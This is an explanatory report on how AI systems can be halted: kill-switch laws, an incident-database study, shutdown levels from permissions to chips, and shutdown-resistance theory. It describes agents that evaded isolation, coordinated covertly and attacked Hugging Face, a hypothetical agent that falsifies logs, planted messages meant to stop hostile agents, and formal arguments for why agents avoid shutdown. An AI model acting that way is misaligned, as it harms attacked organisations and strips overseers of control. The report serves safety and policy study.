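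The figure of seven out of forty makes the situation look worse than it is. At least eleven of the forty are voluntary commitments, standards or principles, which cannot contain binding requirements. Thirteen more are the chatbot laws, which Perez counts separately even though they address the same problem. Counting them as one would make the figure seven out of twenty-eight.

The survey also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is unsafe to operate, but that power comes from its transport code. Leaving such laws out is reasonable in a study of what AI law contains, but it understates what governments can already do to stop an AI system that drives a car or advises a doctor. The survey's findings are most informative about systems that no older regulator covers, such as general-purpose agents.

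For those systems, the survey supports the claim that existing rules do not secure the ability to stop. It offers less support for a separate statute, because the most developed provisions in it, from the EU and Vietnam, are articles in general AI laws. Legislators could fill most of the gaps by adding to those articles.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

Perez also looked at what happened when AI systems caused harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400. Each read a summary and up to eight news reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers, and had to decide:

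- whether the AI system was central to the harm
- what stopped it, if anything did
- whether something else could have stopped it

Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he settled some cases himself and others by rules he had set in advance. He decided any remaining cases against his own thesis.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 ended as follows:

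| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as the developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. That is less impressive than it sounds, because "nothing" was so often the answer that two careless coders would also have agreed much of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then:

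κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. The overall result still looks fairly solid, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout had no stop. But Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed five, so both models can make the same mistake.

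Reporting bias is a bigger problem than coding error. The database collects things that went wrong, and a system stopped before it hurt anyone is much less likely to make the news. The true share of dangerous episodes that end in a stop must therefore be higher than 20%, perhaps much higher.

The meaning of "no stop" is also unclear. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already done. Yet he counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

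Halts are rare among reported harms, and people who want separate rules can fairly point this out. But many of the 972 incidents were not emergencies that a shutdown could have ended. Most of the database concerns deepfakes, defamation, misinformation and biased decisions. Switching off an image generator does not remove a fake photograph that somebody has already published.

Built-in cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops, about 13%. This fits Perez's view that lawmakers should think about institutions and not only about a switch, and it also fits the doubts of critics such as Thierer that a mandated kill switch would achieve much. But reporting bias probably affects this figure more than any other, because an automatic cut-off that works in half a second may leave nothing to report, while a court case or a government order usually reaches the newspapers.

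Agencies and courts ordered 99 of the stops. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Many of the 99 orders presumably rested on the kinds of law that the survey leaves out. This is decent evidence that general law can often be used to stop AI systems, at least where a field already has a regulator or there is time to go to court.

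### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also assessed whether a stop had been feasible in each incident and found none in which it was impossible even in principle. Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, he judged that somebody could have used an existing stop in 340. A duty to build a stop would have changed little in those cases. They support the view that monitoring and clear responsibility should come first.

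In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional authority in 506 of them and as technology in 126. On its face, this is his best evidence for new legal powers and duties, since it suggests that in most cases people had the technical means to stop the system but nobody had the authority to do so or to make someone else do so.

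The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents (kappa 0.32), and there is no agreement rate for whether authority or technology was missing. That choice is hard to make in a typical case such as COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Perez classifies this as missing authority. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to the program and allowed its use with some cautions, so one could equally say that a court had the authority and chose not to use it.

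One coding rule affects the result even more. Perez decided in advance that harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, would count as missing authority, because what victims mainly lack is a legal right to have the material removed. Claude appears to cite that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases counted as missing authority. Without those 331 cases, the split would be 175 for authority and 126 for technology, or 58% to 42%. If they counted as missing technology instead, authority would account for only 28% of the total. Perez tested a milder change that affected only 78 cases, and authority's share fell from 80% to 68% at the lowest. He accepts that the finding depends heavily on how one classifies these harms.

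Removing a deepfake is also a different task from shutting down a dangerous system, so the 506 cases support a right to have harmful content removed at least as much as they support a power to order an emergency shutdown.

The pattern reverses for agents. Perez called a system agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps with limited human supervision. Among the cases where such a system could have had a stop but didn't, 5 lacked authority and 30 lacked technology. The split was similar for harms to people's physical safety, with 13 cases lacking authority and 51 lacking technology. The more common problem for agents was that nobody had built a stop. This favours a duty to be able to stop a system over a public power to order a stop, because an order achieves little if the operator has no working stop. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the duty is in a kill-switch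 statute or a general safety law.

There are only 35 cases, and they are not a random sample. If they were, the usual 95% margin of error would put the share with missing authority between 6% and 29%, so technology would still clearly be the larger gap. The models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Perez had not planned this comparison in advance.

Most of the 30 cases of missing technology also involved agents unlike those in the present debate. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, which often failed to detect a hazard in time. Only six involved software agents, the kind that might pay invoices or break into a computer network. Among all 1,213 incidents, Perez found just two in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic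 in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of their 120 incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion ended

The study's data end in May 2026, so they don't include the most relevant incident, which happened that July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

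Hugging Face's security staff, helped by the company's own AI agents, detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, according to Perez, who relies on OpenAI's statement and later reports. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it disclosed this on 21 July. At first, only one system seemed to be involved. The scale became public only on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings.

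No AI-specific law or company commitment that Perez examined would have required anyone to stop the agents. The EU's requirement for a stop button did not yet apply, and it would not have covered the agents anyway because OpenAI was testing them and not selling them as a high-risk system. SB 53 requires reports but does not require a company to halt a model, and its provision on deceptive models excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's framework relies on containment to deal with a misbehaving model and has no procedure for halting one that is already running.

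Supporters of separate rules can point to that gap. But a legal duty to have an off switch would not have helped until OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. The incident also shows the limit of relying on victims to stop agents. Hugging Face had skilled staff and capable AI tools, which a small company or a local hospital might not have. If the agents had turned to another target, the next victim would have had to detect and stop them again.

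## What it takes to halt a running AI system

Every way of halting an AI system has a limit that depends on which part of the system it acts on. In July, for example, Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. A developer can reliably halt a model that runs only on its own servers. An agent that works through many other companies' accounts is harder to halt, and nobody can promise to halt a model whose weights are on unknown machines.

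### Five levels

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into levels, from the software that lets an AI system act down to the hardware and buildings it needs. At each level, an "intervention owner" has technical control of the switch, and the halt can be narrow or broad. The table applies this scheme to five levels. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the owner has prepared and already decided to act.

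| Level | Who controls it | Narrowest and broadest halt | Likely speed | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and agent permissions | The customer who runs the agent; the services that accept its credentials | One permission; every agent the customer runs | Seconds to an hour | The model; tasks the agent has already passed to other services |
| Model serving | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | One account; all users | Seconds to hours | The harness, which may switch to another model |
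| Network | The customer's IT staff, cloud companies, internet providers | One address; a whole network | Minutes on one network, far longer across many | Any computation inside the blocked area |
| Cloud and data centre | The cloud company or the building's operator | One rented machine; a whole building | Minutes to hours | Copies at other sites |
| Chips and power | The building's operator; the electricity company | One chip; part of the grid | Minutes from inside the building, possibly days from outside | The same model on other hardware |

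A halt can be most precise at the application level. The company that runs the invoice agent can stop the harness, and the bank can refuse the agent's credentials, without disturbing anyone else. This works best if the agent has its own login. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular favours giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, blocking the agent would also lock out the clerk. Revocation can also be delayed, because some services issue a temporary digital pass and don't check it again until it expires.

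How hard it is to halt an agent depends largely on what the company allowed it to do months earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other cyber agencies, recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. If an agent can only read invoices and queue payments, the company has two permissions to revoke, whereas an agent with an administrator's password may have created other credentials that nobody recorded.

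At the model-serving level, the developer or the cloud company stops answering requests to the model. Blocking one account takes seconds, and in June Anthropic withdrew two models from all users within hours. The harness keeps running, however, and some customers set theirs to switch to another company's model when the first one is unavailable. The harm may then continue with the second model.

Government cyber experts have focused most on the network level. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the link between an agent and the computers that run its model, because stopping the agent's own processes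 may not be enough, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*.

DIGIT reports that the NCSC also grades network restrictions on a four-level scale. An agent at the lowest level has unrestricted access, while one at the highest has no external access and uses a model hosted on the premises. Such an agent can do little external harm, but it has no internet connection to cut, so someone has to stop the machine to halt it.

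A cloud company can shut down the rented machines that run a model or a harness, and the operator of a data centre can shut down a rack of computers or the whole building. Either one must also turn off the automatic recovery software, which starts a replacement whenever a machine fails. In a colocation centre, where many firms keep their own machines, the operator controls the doors and the electricity but usually not the software, so it usually can't stop one program without cutting power to the whole machine.

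Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, consider cutting a data centre off from the grid a weak backstop at best, partly because data centres have backup power. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environment department. The building's operator can turn off the backup power as well, so there is no need to cut the grid connection if the operator cooperates. Without that cooperation, an AI system may keep running for days after the cut.

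### Three cases

If a criminal uses a hosted model to write extortion letters, the developer can stop the work within seconds of deciding to, because it runs the model and can see which account the requests come from. This is the only one of the three cases in which anyone can assure a halt, but the criminal keeps the letters he already has and may open another account or move to another company's model. A halt is also less certain if he bought access through a reseller, because the developer may see only the reseller's account. It would then have to cut off all of the reseller's customers or wait for the reseller to find the right one.

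An agent that acts through many outside accounts is harder to halt. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access, and it gives the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the hardware.

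In this example the model still runs in one building. Anyone who knows which building and can get its machines shut down can ensure that the agent plans nothing new. Nobody can guarantee that the agent's other effects will stop, because programs it has installed elsewhere may keep running and each outside account stays open until the company that provides it acts. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people and other systems may already have acted on what the AI produced, and switching it off does not reverse those actions.

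The July agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies in that position can defend only against the activity on their own systems. In IT Brew's report, Jason Rebholz, the head of Evoke Security, advises IT teams, in essence, to control their own agents and keep other people's out.

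A website's owner might also try to stop a hostile agent by putting a message in the content it reads. Lee, Kim and Park tested this method in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, using a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The method worked only some of the time, its success depended heavily on the model, and it disrupted harmless agents too. These results are an upper bound, because every agent that started its task in the test was sure to see the message, while an agent on the open internet might never load it.

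Nobody can guarantee a halt once a model's weights are on unknown machines, whether through theft or because the developer released them openly. Very large models are a little easier to halt because they run on expensive chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners a government can find. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Shutting down every known site would also leave stored copies, which somebody could start again a year later.

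*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, published by TechRadar, reports that the British government gave a related reason for rejecting a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill. The government said that blocking models within Britain would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them. This is a good reason not to expect a national switch to deal with open-weight models.

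### How long a halt takes

Even when a halt is certain to work, the system does harm until it takes effect. If harm accumulates at a steady rate *r*, the total harm before everything has stopped is:

*H* = *r*(*d* + *c* + *e* + *f*)

Here *d* is the time to detect the problem, *c* the time to choose what to do, *e* the time to execute the halt, and *f* the time to finish or cancel tasks already under way. The formula slightly overstates the harm if the rate falls during the last stage.

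Suppose the invoice agent sends a fraudster $200 a minute. Staff need four hours to notice, 30 minutes to decide and two minutes to revoke the credentials, and the bank needs 28 minutes to cancel the payments still in its queue. The loss is $60,000 over 300 minutes. A switch that revoked the credentials instantly would save $400, while noticing in two hours instead of four would save $24,000.

The time to execute the halt may therefore matter least, although it is what people usually picture when they talk about a kill switch. Some of the delay is also beyond the company's control. Perez observes that physics sets a train's braking time, and no rule can shorten it. For an AI agent, the fixed part is more likely to be somebody else's procedure, such as the bank's process for cancelling payments.

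Detection does not help if nobody acts on it. A faster shutdown switch would have made almost no difference to events at OpenAI around the July attack. In late May, an internal team saw that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the attack began, OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs to discover that the agents were its own, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

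OpenAI's August rule gives staff about an hour from the first concern to clear a serious alert. If they can't, Axios reports that responders must pause the activity, while CyberScoop reports that the work will pause automatically. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An hour's delay would cost the invoice company $12,000. Knight Capital's faulty router lost an average of more than $10 million a minute, or over $600 million an hour at that rate.

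Companies can decide on a shutdown faster if they have already settled who can stop the system, because staff may otherwise spend the first half hour of an incident finding out whom to call. In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to settle this before deploying an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

All of this becomes more urgent if the harm grows, as it would if an agent used each stolen account to steal more. Suppose the rate of harm doubles every hour. If it starts at *r*₀ an hour and everything stops after *T* hours, the total is:

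*H* = *r*₀(2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2

If the harm starts at the same $200 a minute, or $12,000 an hour, but the rate rises, the total is about $121,000 after three hours and about $537,000 after five. Halting the system two hours sooner prevents 77% of the harm, compared with 40% when the rate was steady.

After a certain point, a company may also be unable to guarantee a halt. Copying a hypothetical model with one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. If an intruder started copying at the first alert, an hour-long shutdown process would finish well after the weights had been copied. For this kind of emergency, a company has to block large transfers automatically and let people review the block afterwards.

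### Why 99% at each site is not enough

A complete halt has to work at every site that runs the model. Suppose there are 100 sites, each halts with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent. The probability that all of them halt is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If an AI system runs at 100 sites and each site independently has a 99% chance of shutting down on command, the chance that at least one keeps running is about 63%. For a 99% chance of a complete halt, each site would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. In the process industry, that failure rate is the boundary between the two highest safety integrity levels.

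The calculation also assumes that someone has a complete list of the sites. If the list omits a site where nothing else stops the model, the probability of a complete halt is zero, however reliable the other switches are.

How much it matters if one site keeps running depends on the danger. If criminals are using the model to send millions of fraudulent messages, halting 99 of 100 equal sites removes about 99% of the problem, and staff can deal with the last one later. If the danger is an agent that copies itself, the last site may be enough to start the others again. Stopping such an agent may therefore require a guarantee that every site will halt. This is much harder to provide than a high success rate, because it has to cover even the sites with the worst equipment and the least attentive staff.

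Failures may not be independent either. If all 100 sites use the same control software, and that software has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the chance of a complete halt rises to 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases no site halts. On average, one site keeps running whether the sites share control software or use separate systems. A company worried about a self-copying agent might prefer the shared system, while one worried mainly about a total failure would prefer separate ones.

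A hostile system could deliberately make several safeguards fail at once. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses, from monitoring to cutting the grid connection, and list reasons why each might fail. They warn against attributing the failure of all the earlier steps to bad luck, because a capable system could cause those failures by deceiving staff, falsifying the monitoring or breaking into the computers that would carry out the order. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

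### What drills and outside checks could show

A surprise drill for the on-call staff would measure all four times in the formula. It would also reveal revoked credentials that still work and sites missing from the list. These are ordinary mistakes, and a company could fix most of them within weeks.

Drills are much less able to prove that failures are rare. If a mechanism passes *n* independent drills without failing once, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about:

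3/*n*

Three hundred successful drills would support a claim that the switch fails less than once in 100 attempts. A claim of less than once in 10,000 would need about 30,000 successful drills. Even if 100 sites each held a drill every week and the company could combine the results, this would take almost six years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

Drills also test only the situations that someone thought to stage. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each, and Axios reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight attacks every time. A single average would hide this pattern. If every attack had the same chance of detection, ten trials would be nearly certain to catch each one at least once. A shutdown mechanism could likewise work in nearly every drill but fail whenever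 an agent uses one particular route. A system with its own reasons to avoid shutdown is more likely to find that route.

Outside testers can look for such routes. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. An inspector could test a shutdown mechanism the same way, choose when the drill happens, and measure network traffic and electricity use instead of relying on the company's own screen. According to Gulf News, California's governor asked experts in September to recommend both emergency shutoffs and independent checks of this kind.

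The company should not decide how much the inspector sees. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June, when people could have stopped the agents most easily. An inspector verifying a shutdown must also examine the alerts that did not lead to one.

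### Reaching machines that nobody has listed

Drills, however frequent, do not help with copies on unknown machines. Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of emergency measure, most of which try to address this problem. The paper does not grade the readiness of these measures, but it does grade a longer list of non-emergency measures, some of which would also help in an emergency. The last column shows the closest of these. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "Medium" means that the measure still needs significant work, and "Low" means that nobody has a working prototype.

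| Emergency measure | What it might involve | Closest graded measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking down rogue AIs | Tracing network addresses to hardware; tools that detect AI-written text | Tracking chip shipments: High. Location tracking built into chips: Low |
| Reducing their spread | Identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms; finding security holes in advance; asking the public not to cooperate | Limiting open release of models: High. Securing model weights: Medium |
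| Last-resort shutdown | Closing data centres; if the AI has spread further, shutting down parts of the grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons or cyberweapons | Restrictions at data centres: High. Restrictions built into chips: Low. Restrictions on consumer computers: Low |
| Circuit breakers on infrastructure | Fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains | None |

The grades are highest for measures that act on known buildings and companies, and lowest for those that would have to work inside chips or private homes. Limiting open release is graded "High" because it is technically feasible, but governments would still have to agree to do it. The extreme measures in the third row are only suggestions for research. They could do enormous damage, since a pulse that disabled every computer in a city would also disable its hospitals.

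A chip with an off-switch inside would avoid the search altogether. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Every block works as a dead man's switch, which halts its part of the chip unless it keeps receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Each block would work as follows:

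1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and, if it matches, increases the allowance.
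5. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The same arithmetic that made 100 sites hard to halt makes a chip with many blocks hard to unlock. Someone who wants to use the chip without a licence has to get past the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker had to defeat all of 1,000 blocks and succeeded with each one 99% of the time, independently, the chance of unlocking the chip would be about one in 23,000. This again depends on independence, and a design flaw shared by all the blocks could open every one of them, so Petrie suggests using several designs in each chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography.

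Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Manufacturers would find it harder to fit the blocks into the layout and check that every path through the chip passes several of them. Somebody would also have to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for tampering. The authoriser would have to protect its keys, since a thief could use them to license any chip, and losing them could permanently disable every chip.

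The design is slow as an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate work. If the authoriser stopped issuing weekly licences at a random moment, a chip in steady use would run for another three and a half days on average. Each licence allows a number of operations, not hours, so a lightly used chip could run for longer if it stayed switched on. The halt would also stop all work on the chip, not just the dangerous model, though Petrie thinks later versions could issue licences for particular models. Embedded switches are therefore better suited to stolen chips, or to a crisis that lasts for weeks, than to an intrusion that spreads in hours.

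Petrie reports no prototype of this design. An earlier proposal of his would use the security features and software that chips already have. It would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat it more easily. Experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) give reasons to doubt security claims that such attackers have not tested. One said that whenever security researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a device built to guard secret keys, they had broken its guarantees. Petrie recommends these modules for storing the authoriser's keys. Experts also said that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products.

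NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such switches create single points of failure and would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The comparison only partly fits Petrie's proposal, because its blocks would be public and would hold no secret in the main design. But the authoriser's key could still be a single point of failure, even if several parties had to cooperate to use it. NVIDIA's objection is to control by outsiders. In September it launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries.

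The proposed US Chip Security Act includes a provision that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. The group favours using a signal's travel time to estimate a chip's location to within about 50 miles, and says a software update could add this check to chips. The check would help officials find the machines but not shut them down.

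A different proposal from October would have manufacturers replace today's AI chips with chips that can run models but can't practically train new ones, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. By itself, this would leave every existing model running, although manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models. Both this plan and Petrie's depend on new hardware, which takes years to design and longer to replace the old. Until then, anyone with the older chips and a copy of a model's weights can keep running it.

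## Whether an AI system can be built to accept being switched off

Revoked credentials, closed data centres and chip licences all halt an AI system from outside. Researchers have also tried to design systems that would not resist being halted. They have proved several results about when this is possible, but these depend on conditions that nobody can yet guarantee in a real model.

### Why a system might avoid shutdown

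The usual argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. A system that pursues a goal will normally achieve less of it once somebody switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, borrow a line from one of their number, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If the invoice agent's only goal were to pay as many invoices as possible, a clerk with an off switch would be an obstacle, much like a daily limit at the bank. (In this literature an agent "prefers" an option if it reliably chooses it. The word implies nothing about feelings.)

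Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. An agent that shuts down enters a state it can't leave, whereas most other states keep further options open. If an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of the three, it will choose shutdown one time in three. With 99 rooms, it will do so one time in 100. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they offer no extended argument for this.

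However, developers don't pick goals at random. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a later theorem that treats an agent as equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He says that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because it has never encountered one. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these other goals can outweigh staying switched on. So there is good reason to expect some agents to avoid shutdown, but no proof that most would.

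### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design that gives an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the agent tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to the human is *U*. It can take the action at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

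Suppose the invoice agent is considering an unusual payment. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the payment is correct and worth +10 to the company, and a 0.4 probability that it is a mistake worth −10. The clerk knows which is true and always makes the right decision.

| The agent's choice | Payment is correct (0.6) | Payment is a mistake (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
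| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the clerk | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than paying at once. In general, if E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs, the gain from letting a rational human decide is:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain from waiting can't be negative, because the clerk chooses after learning whether the payment is correct, while the agent has to choose before. But an agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure the payment is correct, paying at once and waiting are both worth 10.

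Clerks also make mistakes. If this one decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*

Paying at once is still worth 2, so the agent prefers to act once *e* exceeds 0.4. If the agent were 99% sure that the payment was correct, it would prefer to act once *e* exceeded 0.01. Because the stakes are equal on both sides, the agent waits only if the clerk is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. An agent that is completely certain will not wait for a clerk who might make a mistake.

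That is sensible behaviour for an agent that judges its own reliability well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent follows the same reasoning, and will overrule the clerk exactly when it is wrongly sure of itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for imperfectly rational humans. The agent must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, although uncertainty may not be enough.

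Developers can't fix this by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with no idea which invoices are correct can't pick a sensible one to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information in their game. An agent with other sources, such as the internet or a company's files, might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

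### Agents that learn from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, address a narrower problem. They assume that the developers have given the agent a correct reward for its task, and ask whether repeated interruptions would teach it the wrong behavior. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for a trip outside is then 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

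Orseau and Armstrong propose letting an interruption temporarily override the agent's choice of action while keeping it from affecting what the agent learns. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will choose the best option afterwards, so a forced stop does not lower the value. Sarsa uses whatever action actually came next, including a forced one, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. They prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible with a small change.

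The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite world in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can never make an irreversible mistake. The agent must also keep exploring forever, so the button can't work every time while the agent is learning. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent in a much wider range of worlds, where the chance that the button works after *t* steps is about 1 − 1/log *t*. After a million steps, the button would still fail about 7% of the time. That failure rate is too high for an emergency stop, though a company could avoid the problem by finishing the training before adding the button.

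Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm could be adapted in this way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible in their standard form, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family, so the proof for Q-learning is little evidence that current AI agents are safely interruptible.

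A safely interruptible agent may also stop in an unsafe state. It acts as if no interruption is coming, so it has no reason to put its work in order beforehand, as the invoice agent would need to. Orseau and Armstrong left this problem open and thought it might need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that this combination is hard to achieve. As Thorstad sets it out, the first makes six assumptions about the agent:

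- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It favours a higher chance of a better result.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between results to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

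If this agent can influence the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers what it expects to happen without one. It will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards. Thornley's work also suggests that agents will often interfere even when they lose something by doing so. Perez sees a trade-off, because patience and the ability to tell good options from bad make an agent more useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere.

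Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the sixth. He draws a comparison with his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that would rather keep running might likewise prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes would count defying it as a bad result in itself. Thornley doubts that developers could easily train an agent to be averse to interfering with the button. Thorstad answers that they need to train this aversion only if the agent is already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

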